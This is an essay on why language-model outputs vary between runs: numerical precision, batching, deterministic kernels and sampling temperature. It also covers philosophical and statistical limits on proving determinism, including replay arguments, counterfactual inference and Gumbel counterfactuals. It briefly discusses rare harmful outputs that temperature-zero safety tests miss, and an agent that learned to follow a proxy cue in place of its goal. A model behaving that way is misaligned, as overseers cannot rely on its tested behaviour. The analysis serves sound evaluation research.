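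The nine-point figure looks large because the AIME set has only 30 problems, so it represents fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1.04 points. But the length of its answers still varied by about 2,800 tokens, so individual answers can differ greatly even when average accuracy is stable. The two models that did not reason at length varied much less in both accuracy and length.

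Yuan and colleagues give an example of two runs diverging. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a logit gap of 0.125. The models used BF16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits, in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next number would have been enough to remove the lead "know" had.

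With FP32, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits, the reasoning model's AIME accuracy was the same in all twelve conditions, though small differences remained on other tests. FP32 numbers take up twice as much memory as BF16 numbers, so Yuan and colleagues built a system that stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for the calculations.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside different questions and measured how far the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens moved. About 90 per cent moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1 per cent moved by 5 points or more. However, about 90 per cent of those tokens had a probability below 0.1, so they were unlikely to be chosen anyway. The large shifts were concentrated among tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

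The logits shifted by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the softmax formula converts similar logit shifts into different changes in probability, which explains the pattern. With two candidate tokens, increasing the gap between their logits by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. Small numerical differences therefore matter mostly when the top tokens have similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how much repeated runs would differ.

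The shifts grew with batch size but hardly varied between GPUs or between models of different sizes. Fu and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on one GPU at a time, and larger models that run on several GPUs may vary more.

These shifts mean that setting a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer either. Suppose a busier server lowers the probability of A in the sorting example from 0.731 to 0.729. Most random numbers still give the same choice, but a draw of 0.730 now gives B. The chance of a draw landing between the two values is only 0.002, but small chances add up over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 0.001 chance of changing, at least one would change in about 63 per cent of answers.

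### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, to work this way. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The repeatable versions were also slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, the standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that within weeks a team had added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. A similar program, vLLM, now has a repeatable mode too.

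Neither mode works in every case. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and initial sampler state always give bit-identical logits at every position that both runs reach. Besides changing the batch, they varied whether the server processed the prompt all at once or in pieces, whether it reused stored results from an earlier request, and whether it computed the logits while generating an answer or while processing the same text as input.

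They tested two versions of each program's repeatable mode. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions passed every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between writing and reading. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four versions failed some comparisons of every kind. These failures may not have changed any answers, because two sets of logits can differ in the last digit and still lead to the same token. But they show that a setting labelled "deterministic" may be deterministic only for some models and some ways of running them.

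Qin and colleagues built their own program, Vosti, and used software to check a proof that it meets their definition. The proof assumes that components such as the compiler work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The definition requires only that answers stay the same, so a system could meet it while giving the same wrong answer every time.

Estimates of how much determinism slows a server vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that kernels of the kind Thinking Machines Lab introduced cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose output fell by 56 per cent when only one of its eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time rose by only about 1.8 per cent. But that figure comes from the system's builders,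 and Zhao and colleagues measured the older kernels to show that their own method is faster.

Zhao and colleagues' method keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. The server reads each prompt separately. While it generates the answers, it fills any empty places in the batch with dummy requests so that the batch size never changes. It also gives each request its own series of random numbers, which stays with the request if the server moves it to another place in the batch. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with the repeatable kernels and 32.6 with this method. Zhao and colleagues do not promise the same answers if the hardware, kernel version or number format changes, since any of these can change the arithmetic.

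### The case against a single output

Joshi and colleagues think that making a model give one answer to each prompt is the wrong goal. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they argue that an evaluator who sees only one will misjudge what the model can do and how it can fail. In the sorting example, a test at temperature zero would produce A every time, so the evaluator would never learn that users who run the model at temperature 1 get B about 27% of the time.

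The choice of temperature matters most when testing for rare and dangerous behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1 per cent of the time at the temperature the public uses, a test at temperature zero will probably never reveal it. Someone who samples 300 answers at the public temperature has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

To test their view, Joshi and colleagues took four sets of language questions, reworded them without changing the correct answers, and gave both versions to 17 models. They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. For Anthropic's Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 at temperature zero, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common one. Most other models improved too.

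That comparison changes the temperature and also replaces a single answer with a vote among ten. Voting tends to cancel occasional mistakes, so the experiment does not show that one sampled answer would be more robust than one answer at temperature zero.

Repeatable arithmetic does not require temperature zero, though Joshi and colleagues also treat it as if it did. An evaluator can keep the temperature at 1 and run the model with 1,000 different seeds to see the range of its answers. With repeatable kernels, she can then rerun any seed that produced an alarming answer and get the same answer again. Their argument is a good reason for not judging a model by one run at temperature zero, but not for wanting arithmetic that varies with server load. They say that variation should reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise, and they accept that engineers need repeatable modes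 for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything.

### From one token to a different action

A changed token may alter only the wording in a chat, but an agent's program may read it as an instruction. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-support agent handling a disputed refund and, for simplicity, treat each of its four possible actions as one token.

| Action | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Random numbers that select it |
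|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | Below 0.637 |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| Ask the customer a question | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.981 and above |

A draw of 0.63 makes the agent look up the order, and a draw of 0.64 makes it pass the case to an employee. Suppose the order record shows that the parcel never arrived. In the first run, the agent adds this fact to its text, which raises the probability of a refund at the next step. In the second run, the agent never sees the record, and the customer waits for the employee, who may decide differently. The two runs now have different texts, so using the same random numbers from then on would not make them match again.

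A shift in the logits can have the same effect as a different draw. If a change in the batch lowered the first probability from 0.637 to 0.629, the draw of 0.63 would also send the case to a person. Hydari and Iqbal give this example as an illustration and did not measure how often real agents split this way. Many splits must be harmless, as when two runs word the same search differently. But a small change in a database query may do harm, because a query for customers whose status is "active" returns a different list from one that also includes "pending" customers.

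The program around the model can also make runs differ. It assembles the model's input from the user's request, instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and sometimes the date, so a user who types the same question on two days may be giving the model two different inputs. The program also handles tools that respond too slowly and model output that doesn't fit the required format, so a one-second delay can cause a retry in one run but not in another.

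| Layer | What can differ between runs | When it can be repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random numbers | If someone fixes the seed, or sets the temperature to zero, and the logits stay the same |
| Arithmetic and serving | Batch size, hardware, software and model version | On a server whose operator fixes all of these and uses a repeatable mode that works for the model |
| Context | Documents, memory, instructions and the date | If someone saved the exact text that the model received |
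| Program around the model | Retries, time limits and the way it reads the output | If its version and the timing of events stay the same |
| Tools and environment | Databases, websites and other people's actions | In a test with recorded or simulated responses, but not in live use |

An engineer with her own server can make the first four layers repeatable, though the timing of events may be hard to keep the same. A customer of a commercial service usually controls much less. The service may let her set a seed but promise only to try to give consistent answers, because the company can change its hardware and software.

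Nobody can make a live environment repeatable. If the support agent issues a refund, the account changes, so a second run gives the agent a different case. Replaying recorded responses avoids this problem only while the agent does what it did before. If it passes the case to a person this time, the recording contains no reply from that person, and the engineer has to invent one.

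## Why can a single choice not show whether it was determined?

To find out whether the support agent had to pass the refund case to a person, an engineer would have to see the same moment again with nothing changed. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined doing this with a human choice. Alice chooses between lying and telling the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state before her choice and lets events run again, repeating this a thousand times.

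### What the replays would show

Pruss (2022) lists three patterns that such replays might produce. The agent might make the same choice every time. The proportion of one choice might settle at some number between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. Or the proportion might never settle.

If Alice told the truth in even one replay, determinism would be false, because the same complete state would have led to two different futures. Priestley would be wrong too, but Edwards's claim about the strongest motive could still be true if chance had affected Alice's motives after the point God returned to.

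A long run of lies would be weaker evidence for determinism than one truthful answer would be against it. If Alice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth in each replay, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance that she lied in all of 100 replays. And even if she would lie in every possible replay, something other than her strongest motive might have determined the choice.

Nobody can run this replay experiment on a person. We can't restore a brain to an earlier state, and if the whole universe were rolled back, an observer inside it would be rolled back too and remember nothing. Van Inwagen has to suppose that we are "somehow suitably placed, metaphysically speaking" to watch. Giving Alice a similar choice tomorrow is not a replay, because she will remember today's choice.

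The reset also has to be complete. An engineer who reruns the sorting example without restoring the random number generator will see both choices, even if the system is deterministic. Van Inwagen stipulates that God's reset is complete, but an engineer who sees different outcomes has to consider whether she failed to restore something.

### Van Inwagen's argument and Buchak's reply

Van Inwagen assumed that Alice's choice was not determined and asked whether it could then be free. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* illustrates his argument with a count in which Alice lies 35 times in the first 100 replays, 326 times in the first 1,000 and 3,076 times in the first 10,000. We would become confident that the proportion was settling at 30 per cent. The natural explanation is that Alice has a 30 per cent chance of lying each time, including the original occasion. Van Inwagen concludes that her lie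 was a matter of chance, like the fall of a biased coin, and so was not free.

The argument does not depend on how Alice comes to choose. It is therefore as much a problem for Clarke and Reid, who held that the agent herself begins the action, as for someone who thinks that a random event in the brain settles the choice.

Most critics reject van Inwagen's last step and say that an act can have a definite probability and still be free. Buchak asks why the proportion should settle at all. Van Inwagen's reason is the law of large numbers, which says that the proportion of heads in many tosses will probably be close to the coin's chance of landing heads. But the law applies only if that chance exists and is the same on every toss. Van Inwagen can't assume that Alice has a fixed chance of lying, because he is using the replays to show that she has one.

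Buchak describes a sequence of replays in which the proportion of lies never settles. Alice lies once, tells the truth 9 times, lies 90 times, tells the truth 900 times, and so on. She lies in 10 per cent of the first 10 replays, 91 per cent of the first 100, 9.1 per cent of the first 1,000 and about 91 per cent of the first 10,000. Buchak argues that nothing in the thought experiment makes such a sequence even unlikely.

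In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, Schlosser defends the thought experiment against Buchak. In Buchak's example, Alice's choices over many replays come in longer and longer blocks of the same choice. One reason to doubt the example is that every replay starts from the same state, so nothing in Alice or her surroundings could keep count of the replays. Buchak could answer that the pattern looks suspicious only to someone who already expects a fixed chance. I think that answer is fair, but it means nobody could predict anything about Alice's choices, not even how often she will lie.

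Buchak also asks whether physics requires every choice to have a probability. Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, she says that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if someone makes a measurement, but not the probability that they will make one. She grants that this is controversial. The claim is also harder to defend if a decision is a small physical event of the kind quantum mechanics describes.

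### One outcome per occasion

A replay keeps every condition the same, but researchers more often want to know what an agent would have chosen on the same occasion if one thing had been different, such as the wording of the prompt. Nobody observes this counterfactual choice, because the agent received only one of the prompts. Similarly, a doctor can't both give and withhold an aspirin for the same headache, so only one of the two outcomes can be seen. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

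Researchers usually deal with the problem by comparing groups. Suppose they randomly give each of 1,000 agents either prompt 1 or prompt 2 and record one choice from each. Half of the agents given prompt 1 choose A, and so do half of those given prompt 2. At least three very different populations would produce this result.

| Population | A under both prompts | B under both prompts | A under prompt 1 only | A under prompt 2 only | Share choosing A under either prompt |
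|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt never matters | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The prompt always matters | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The prompt matters to half | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

The experiment shows that changing the prompt has no effect on average, but it can't show whether the prompt affects every agent or none. An agent that chose A under prompt 1 would also have chosen A under prompt 2 if the prompt never matters, but would have chosen B if it always matters. Adding more agents would only measure the two 50 per cent figures more precisely.

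Experiments are more informative when the effect is large. Suppose 90 per cent choose A under prompt 1 and only 20 per cent under prompt 2. Then the prompt must matter to at least 70 per cent of the agents, since otherwise the two figures could not be so far apart. It can matter to at most 90 per cent, because at least 10 per cent must choose A both times for the figures to add up to 110. In general, if the shares are *a* and *b*, the share *d* of agents whose choice depends on the prompt satisfies

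$$|a-b|\;\le\; d\;\le\;\min(a+b,\;2-a-b)$$

When both shares are one half, the limits are 0 and 1, so the experiment excludes nothing.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can test

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, worked out in general which statements of this kind an experimenter can check. They start with a diagram that shows which variables may influence which, and assume the experimenter has the results of every possible experiment on them. A counterfactual statement is testable if those results and the diagram fix its probability. To prove that a statement is not testable, they look for two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give the statement different probabilities.

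One of their proofs uses models much like the populations in the table. Each agent has a hidden coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails. In the first model, the agent chooses A if the coin shows heads, whatever the prompt. In the second, it chooses A if the coin shows heads under prompt 1 or tails under prompt 2. In both models, half of the agents choose A under each prompt, although the prompt never affects an agent's choice in the first model and always does in the second. Both models fit the diagram, which shows only that the prompt may influence the choice.

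Some counterfactual statements about agents that saw a different prompt are testable, however. Suppose the operators normally decide which prompt each agent gets. They give prompt 1 to 60 per cent of the agents, and 80 per cent of these choose A, which is 48 per cent of all the agents. Researchers then give prompt 1 to a random sample of the whole population, and 62 per cent choose A. The extra 14 points must come from the agents that would normally have got prompt 2. They make up 40 per cent of the population, so the share of them that would choose A under prompt 1 is

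$$\frac{0.62-0.60\times 0.80}{0.40}=0.35$$

This calculation works whenever there are only two prompts. With three or more, Shpitser and Pearl show that whether it works depends on the diagram. Even with two, we can't use it to work out how many of the agents that got prompt 2 and chose B would have chosen A under prompt 1. That question is conditional on the choice the agent actually made, and experiments alone do not determine the answer here.

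Further assumptions can make such questions answerable. If prompt 1 never turns an agent away from A, then the share of agents whose choice depends on the prompt is the difference between the two groups in how often they choose A. In the original experiment that difference is zero, so the prompt would affect no agent's choice. The statistician Philip Dawid argued that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because they can't test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that we must analyse counterfactuals to learn which ones are testable and what assumptions the rest would need. They are right, but the assumption that prompt 1 never turns an agent away from A needs support from something other than the experiment's two 50 per cent figures.

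### Fixed choosers and random choosers

The table assumes that each agent has a definite answer to each prompt. But the experiment would give the same results if each agent instead picked A with probability one half, whatever the prompt, so it cannot distinguish agents that always answer a prompt the same way from agents that choose at random.

Suppose 70 per cent of a large population always choose A and the other 30 per cent always choose B. In another population, every agent chooses A with probability 0.7. If we observe one choice from each agent, we expect 70 per cent of the choices to be A in both populations, and no statistical test on those choices could tell the populations apart. We can tell them apart if we observe two choices from each agent.

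| Two choices by the same agent | Fixed choosers | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| B, then B | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| A, then B | 0% | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| B, then A | 0% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
| Both choices the same | 100% | 58% |

Many populations lie between these extremes. If half of the agents choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but the two choices agree 66 per cent of the time. In general, if the agents' probabilities have mean *m* and variance *v*, the rate of agreement is

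$$1-2m(1-m)+2v$$

With *m* = 0.7 this is 0.58 + 2*v*, so a second choice from each agent measures how much the agents differ.

A company that has only its logs cannot tell whether its model's choices were determined. Suppose the model chose A in 70 per cent of 10,000 conversations with different users. The conversations may have differed in ways that determined the choice each time, or the model might have split 70–30 on every conversation if it were repeated many times. The company can find out by running each conversation twice with fresh random numbers.

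The comparison is valid only if an agent's second choice is independent of its first and its disposition stays the same. People often remember what they chose and repeat it to be consistent, which makes a random chooser look fixed. They may also learn or change their minds, so their choices can differ even if each one was determined. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment with lotteries, for example, people became more consistent over five rounds. Separate runs of a language model avoid the memory problem if the text of the second run includes nothing from the first.

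Even under ideal conditions, the rate of agreement does not show whether the choices were determined. An agent that follows a pseudo-random generator is deterministic, but if the generator picks A 70 per cent of the time, two of the agent's choices would agree only about 58 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses A 100 times running might still have a small chance of choosing B. The second choice does show how steady the agent is, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

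The economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter studied the same ambiguity in a more general setting, where people choose from many menus. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) restates their theory in terms of "choice types". A type is a fixed rule for what to pick from every menu, such as "always take the highest option on this ranking". A random utility model fits a set of choice probabilities if we could produce them by drawing a type at random from some fixed distribution and following its rule. Stoye notes that the randomness could come from one person whose valuations vary or from many people who differ.

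McFadden and Richter found a condition that tells us whether any mixture of types will fit. Suppose agents choose between sorting and translating, translating and writing metaphors, and metaphors and sorting. No single ranking can favour the first-named task in all three pairs, so in any mixture of rankings

$$P(\text{sort over translate})+P(\text{translate over metaphors})+P(\text{metaphors over sort})\le 2$$

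If each probability were 0.7, the sum would be 2.1, and no mixture of fixed rankings could produce the choices. More generally, we can list any options from any menus, with repeats allowed, and add up the probabilities of choosing them. The total must never exceed the highest total that a single type could reach. Stoye proves in one paragraph that choice probabilities meet this condition for every such list exactly when some mixture of types would produce them.

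The model in the Bradley-Terry example, for which these probabilities were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.1, passes easily. So a group of agents with fixed rankings, each answering one question, could produce the same percentages as this single erratic model. McFadden and Richter's condition can rule out every mixture of fixed rankings, but when a mixture does fit, the condition can't distinguish variation within agents from variation between them.

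A random utility model can fit the choices of an individual who seems irrational. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who speaks as a firm republican or as a socialist, each with probability one half, every time he gives an opinion. A random utility model fits him perfectly, as it would a parliament divided equally between the two parties. Every member of that parliament could be consistent, but most people would call the politician irrational. In data from two experiments with a total of 26 people, they found four whose most frequent choices violated transitivity even though a random utility model fitted them.

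### One record, two descriptions

In some cases, no record of an agent's choices, however long, can show whether a deterministic rule produced them. Nolland (2025) gives a standard example in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. If an agent's hidden number follows this sequence, and the agent picks A when the number is below one half and B otherwise, its first six choices are A, B, A, A, B, B.

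The starting number fixes all of these choices. But if every starting number is equally likely, the choices have the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. For example, any particular sequence of ten choices has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Each choice reveals one more binary digit of the starting number, and the digits already seen don't help predict the next. An observer who could measure the starting number to ten binary digits would know the first ten choices but nothing about the eleventh.

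Scientists also use models that behave in this way. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, discusses a simple deterministic rule that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used for daily temperatures. If today's temperature is *m*, on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees, tomorrow's is

$$T(m)=4m\left(1-\frac{m}{30}\right)$$

Suppose a thermometer shows only which of eight bands the temperature is in, and one band runs from about 9.3 to 15 degrees. Under Lorenz's rule, a day at 10 degrees is followed by a day at 26.7, and a day at 14 degrees is followed by a day at 29.9, which is in a different band from 26.7. An observer therefore sees that the same reading can be followed by either of two others. Werndl shows that each follows half the time, and that a random model in which each band leads to one of two others with equal probability makes exactly the same predictions as Lorenz's rule.

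Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved general results of this kind. A deterministic and an indeterministic description are observationally equivalent if they allow the same observations and give every sequence of observations the same probability. This requires a probability distribution over the starting states of the deterministic system, and an observer who sees those states only imprecisely. Not every deterministic system looks random. For example, describing the observed behavior of a clock that ticks once a second requires no probabilities between 0 and 1.

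Better instruments do not always reveal whether a system is deterministic. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined a measure of how much new information a system keeps producing. He expected it to be zero for the deterministic models used in science and positive for the random ones, but many deterministic models, including some that obey Newton's laws, have a positive value. For some of them, including the temperature rule, whatever precision we choose, there is a random model that matches the deterministic one to within that precision. If we buy a better thermometer, we may have to replace the random model with a finer one, but there will always be one that fits.

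Werndl showed that the equivalence also holds in the other direction, so every random process has a deterministic description. The easiest way to construct one is to suppose that the system's hidden state lists everything it will ever do. An agent that seems to toss a coin would then be reading A, A, B, A from that list. Nolland reports that Werndl calls this a "cheat", because it puts the whole history into the state and explains none of it. But it shows that no record of choices could refute determinism unless we limit what the hidden state may contain. A necessitarian who explains every surprising choice by supposing another unseen cause relies on the absence of such a limit.

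The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued in 1993 that when two such descriptions fit the evidence, we cannot use it to choose between them. Nolland goes further and thinks we should believe only in what the equivalent descriptions share, such as the possible histories and their probabilities. He thinks the difference between determinism and indeterminism may belong to our descriptions and not to the world. He allows that finer observations may later distinguish between descriptions that now fit equally well.

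Werndl replies to Suppes that whether evidence can decide between a deterministic and a random model depends on which observations we mean. If we could observe with unlimited precision, the evidence would decide between them, because a random model with eight temperatures cannot represent the differences that better thermometers would keep finding within each band. With the instruments we have, both models may fit everything we can record.

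Even when a deterministic model and a random model make the same predictions, evidence from other systems may favour one of them. In *On Choosing Between Deterministic and Indeterministic Models*, Werndl (2011) considers a deterministic model based on Newton's laws whose predictions a random model can match. Newtonian models with similar assumptions have succeeded with other systems, which indirectly supports this one. She argues that we should prefer the deterministic model if the random one has no such support. Likewise, we have good reason to trust the laws of collision on Hoefer's billiard table with an obstacle, because they work so well on simpler tables.

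The indirect evidence for determinism is even clearer for a language model's random number generator, because programmers can read its code and have checked the same code on many other machines. We have much less indirect evidence about human choices. Nobody has a well-tested deterministic model of how a brain reaches a decision, and on the standard account of quantum mechanics, the particles in a brain obey laws that give only probabilities.

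## What tests of determinism remain when a choice cannot be repeated?

Although an engineer can read the code of a random number generator, she can't tell what an agent will choose by reading its weights. How much she can learn about a past choice depends on how much she recorded about it. With a complete copy of the agent's state, she can run the choice again, or change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. If she recorded only what the agent did, she has to compare the choice with similar ones.

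### Replaying a saved state

To replay a choice, the engineer restores the text, the weights, the software settings and the state of the random number generator, then lets the agent choose again. If it chooses differently even once, something she didn't restore affects the outcome. That could be physical chance, but on an ordinary server it is much more likely to be the batch size or a tool that returned its result late. If the differences stop when she also fixes the batch size, she has probably found the cause. Differences that continue after she has restored everything she can think of are some evidence of chance, though she may have overlooked something.

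Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose 300 replays all give the original choice. If each replay had a 1 per cent chance of giving a different one, the probability of 300 agreements would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

A higher chance would make the agreement even less likely, so the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a different choice is below about 1 per cent. After *n* replays without a difference, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is 10 per cent for 30 replays and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. The limit never reaches zero, so no number of replays can prove that the choice was determined.

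This calculation requires independent replays under the conditions that matter. Three hundred replays on an idle server provide little evidence about how the system behaves on a busy one. Replays that share a seed also use the same random numbers, so their agreement shows that the arithmetic and the rest of the machinery are repeatable, but 300 of them provide no more evidence about sampling noise than one.

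In the sorting example, 300 replays with the original seed test whether the system is deterministic, and should give A every time. Another 300 with new seeds should give B about 81 times, and measure how well someone who doesn't know the random number generator's state could predict the choice. Neither set shows whether the strongest motive determined the choice, since a program with no motives could produce the same results.

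An engineer has to change something to learn about an agent's motives. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes a simulator that lets her reset or rewind an agent and its surroundings, change the random seed, or start a new branch from any moment. The DeepMind researchers designed the simulator to be deterministic by writing every action and event as a function of earlier states and the seed. It can therefore show what a particular agent responds to, but not whether agents in general are deterministic.

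In one experiment, an agent had to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, and it succeeded about 99 times in 100. Throughout its training, the reward had been on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. When the researchers moved the reward at random without changing the floor, the agent found it only about half the time, because it had been following the floor. A second agent, trained with every combination of floor and reward position, found the reward 99.6 per cent of the time even when the researchers moved it. Replaying the successful runs unchanged would never have revealed this difference.

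### Changing one thing and keeping the noise

Suppose an engineer changes the prompt, runs a language model with new random numbers, and gets a different choice. Either the prompt or the random numbers could have caused the difference. She can isolate the effect of the prompt by reusing the random numbers from the original run.

The engineer can do this with the random utility model, which programmers call the Gumbel-max method. It adds a separate random term to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose A has a logit of 2 and a random term of 0.2, while B has a logit of 1 and a random term of 0.9. The engineer then makes A's list longer, which lowers A's logit to 1.5.

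| | A: score + noise | B: score + noise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | A |
| Longer list for A | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | B |

With the longer list, the model would have written B on this occasion. A would still have had the higher score, but only by 0.5, and the noise added 0.7 more to B than to A. The engineer can also work out that A needed a score above 1.7 to win.

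Two research groups independently applied this method to language models in 2024, building on 2019 work by Michael Oberst and David Sontag. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) saved the random number generator's state at every token. They then replaced one word in a finished answer and had the model rewrite the rest with the original noise. They needed the saved states because the new run starts partway through the answer. Resetting the original seed would have given the first new token the noise used for the first token of the original answer.

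In a hypothetical example of the method, a model says its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and keeps the same noise, the model continues with the colour of lavender. With new noise, it thanks the user for asking instead. An experiment with two real models used 2,000 questions and changed one word in each half of every answer. The rewritten text stayed closer to the original when the models reused the noise.

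The method can also reveal effects that a comparison between groups would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and kept the noise the same. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, dealt with the case where nobody saved the noise. Their method works out which values of the noise could have produced the text and draws from them at random. In the A/B example, an engineer who knows only that A won with scores of 2 and 1 can calculate how likely the longer list was to change the choice. The probability of A is 0.731 with the original prompt and 0.622 with the longer list, so the share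 of A choices that would have become B is

$$\frac{0.731-0.622}{0.731}\approx 0.15$$

So she can say only that there was a 15 per cent chance of a different choice. If she had saved the noise, she would know the choice would have been B.

Ravfogel and colleagues also used the method to examine changes to a model's weights. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris. With the same noise, the edited model wrote Rome in about 55 per cent of cases and still wrote Paris in the rest. Unrelated parts of the sentences often changed too. If researchers try to identify a motive by weakening it inside the network, the choice could therefore change because of a side effect of the edit. Shpitser and Pearl mention the same difficulty with physical experiments, where an attempt to change one variable may also change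 others.

### Why another sampler can give another answer

What a model would have chosen on one past occasion can depend on how the program turns probabilities into a token. Gumbel-max gives each token its own random noise, while the usual decoder draws a single random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. The two methods pick any given token equally often, but they can differ in what they would have picked on a particular occasion.

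Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and something lowers A's score by 1.1 without changing the scores of B and C. This divides A's odds against each of the others by three.

| Option | Original probability | Draws that select it | New probability | Draws that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | Below 0.50 | 0.25 | Below 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 and above | 0.30 | 0.70 and above |

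With the usual decoder, a third of the draws that originally gave B, such as 0.75, give C after the change. This can't happen with Gumbel-max. If B won originally, it had the highest total, and the change lowers only A's total, so B still wins. The usual decoder's result also depends on the order of the list. If B came first, its interval would grow from 0–0.30 to 0–0.45, and every draw that gave B would still give B.

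Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the option that won can lose to a rival only if the change multiplies the rival's probability by more than it multiplies the winner's. Here the change multiplied the probabilities of B and C both by 1.5, so B cannot lose to C. Chatzi and colleagues find the property appealing because it keeps the new text close to the old, but they cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that whether it is appropriate depends on the application.

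I think an engineer investigating a real choice should use the sampler that actually ran, whether or not it has this property. If the program used the usual decoder and drew 0.75, the model would have written C.

With two options, these samplers all give the same rate at which a choice would change. Lowering A's score can only move choices from A to B, so the share of choices that change equals the fall in A's probability. A different kind of sampler could give another rate. For example, Shpitser and Pearl's hidden coin gave A on heads under one prompt and on tails under the other.

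Nobody can inspect the sampler behind a human choice. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their use of Gumbel noise by citing the long use of Thurstone's model in decision research, though Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise. The convention is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about how a brain chooses.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to student essays. They worked out what noise would have made a language model write a student's essay, then reused that noise while asking the model for a version with a different score. Multiplying the noise by a larger number kept the new version closer to the original. Teachers judged the new versions more similar to the students' work than versions produced by other methods. But McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that the language model is only a stand-in for the student, so a revised essay does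 not show what the student would have written.

### Comparing similar occasions

An engineer who has only a log of past choices can compare those made in nearly identical situations. Suppose a support agent received two refund requests with the same product, price, customer history and wording. If it granted one and refused the other, the recorded features did not determine its choice, although something unrecorded may have. If the agent makes the same decision on both requests in all of 300 independent pairs, the rate of disagreement for such pairs is probably below 1 per cent. Its choices in these cases are then easy to predict, but this doesn't show that the agent is deterministic.

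The rate of disagreement also limits how well those features can predict the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent grants a certain kind of refund request with probability *p*. Two such requests get different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If we count a refund as 1 and a refusal as 0, the best forecast is *p*, and its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The smallest average squared error is therefore half the rate of disagreement. If 18 per cent of matched pairs disagree, no forecast that uses only those features can have an average squared error below 0.09.

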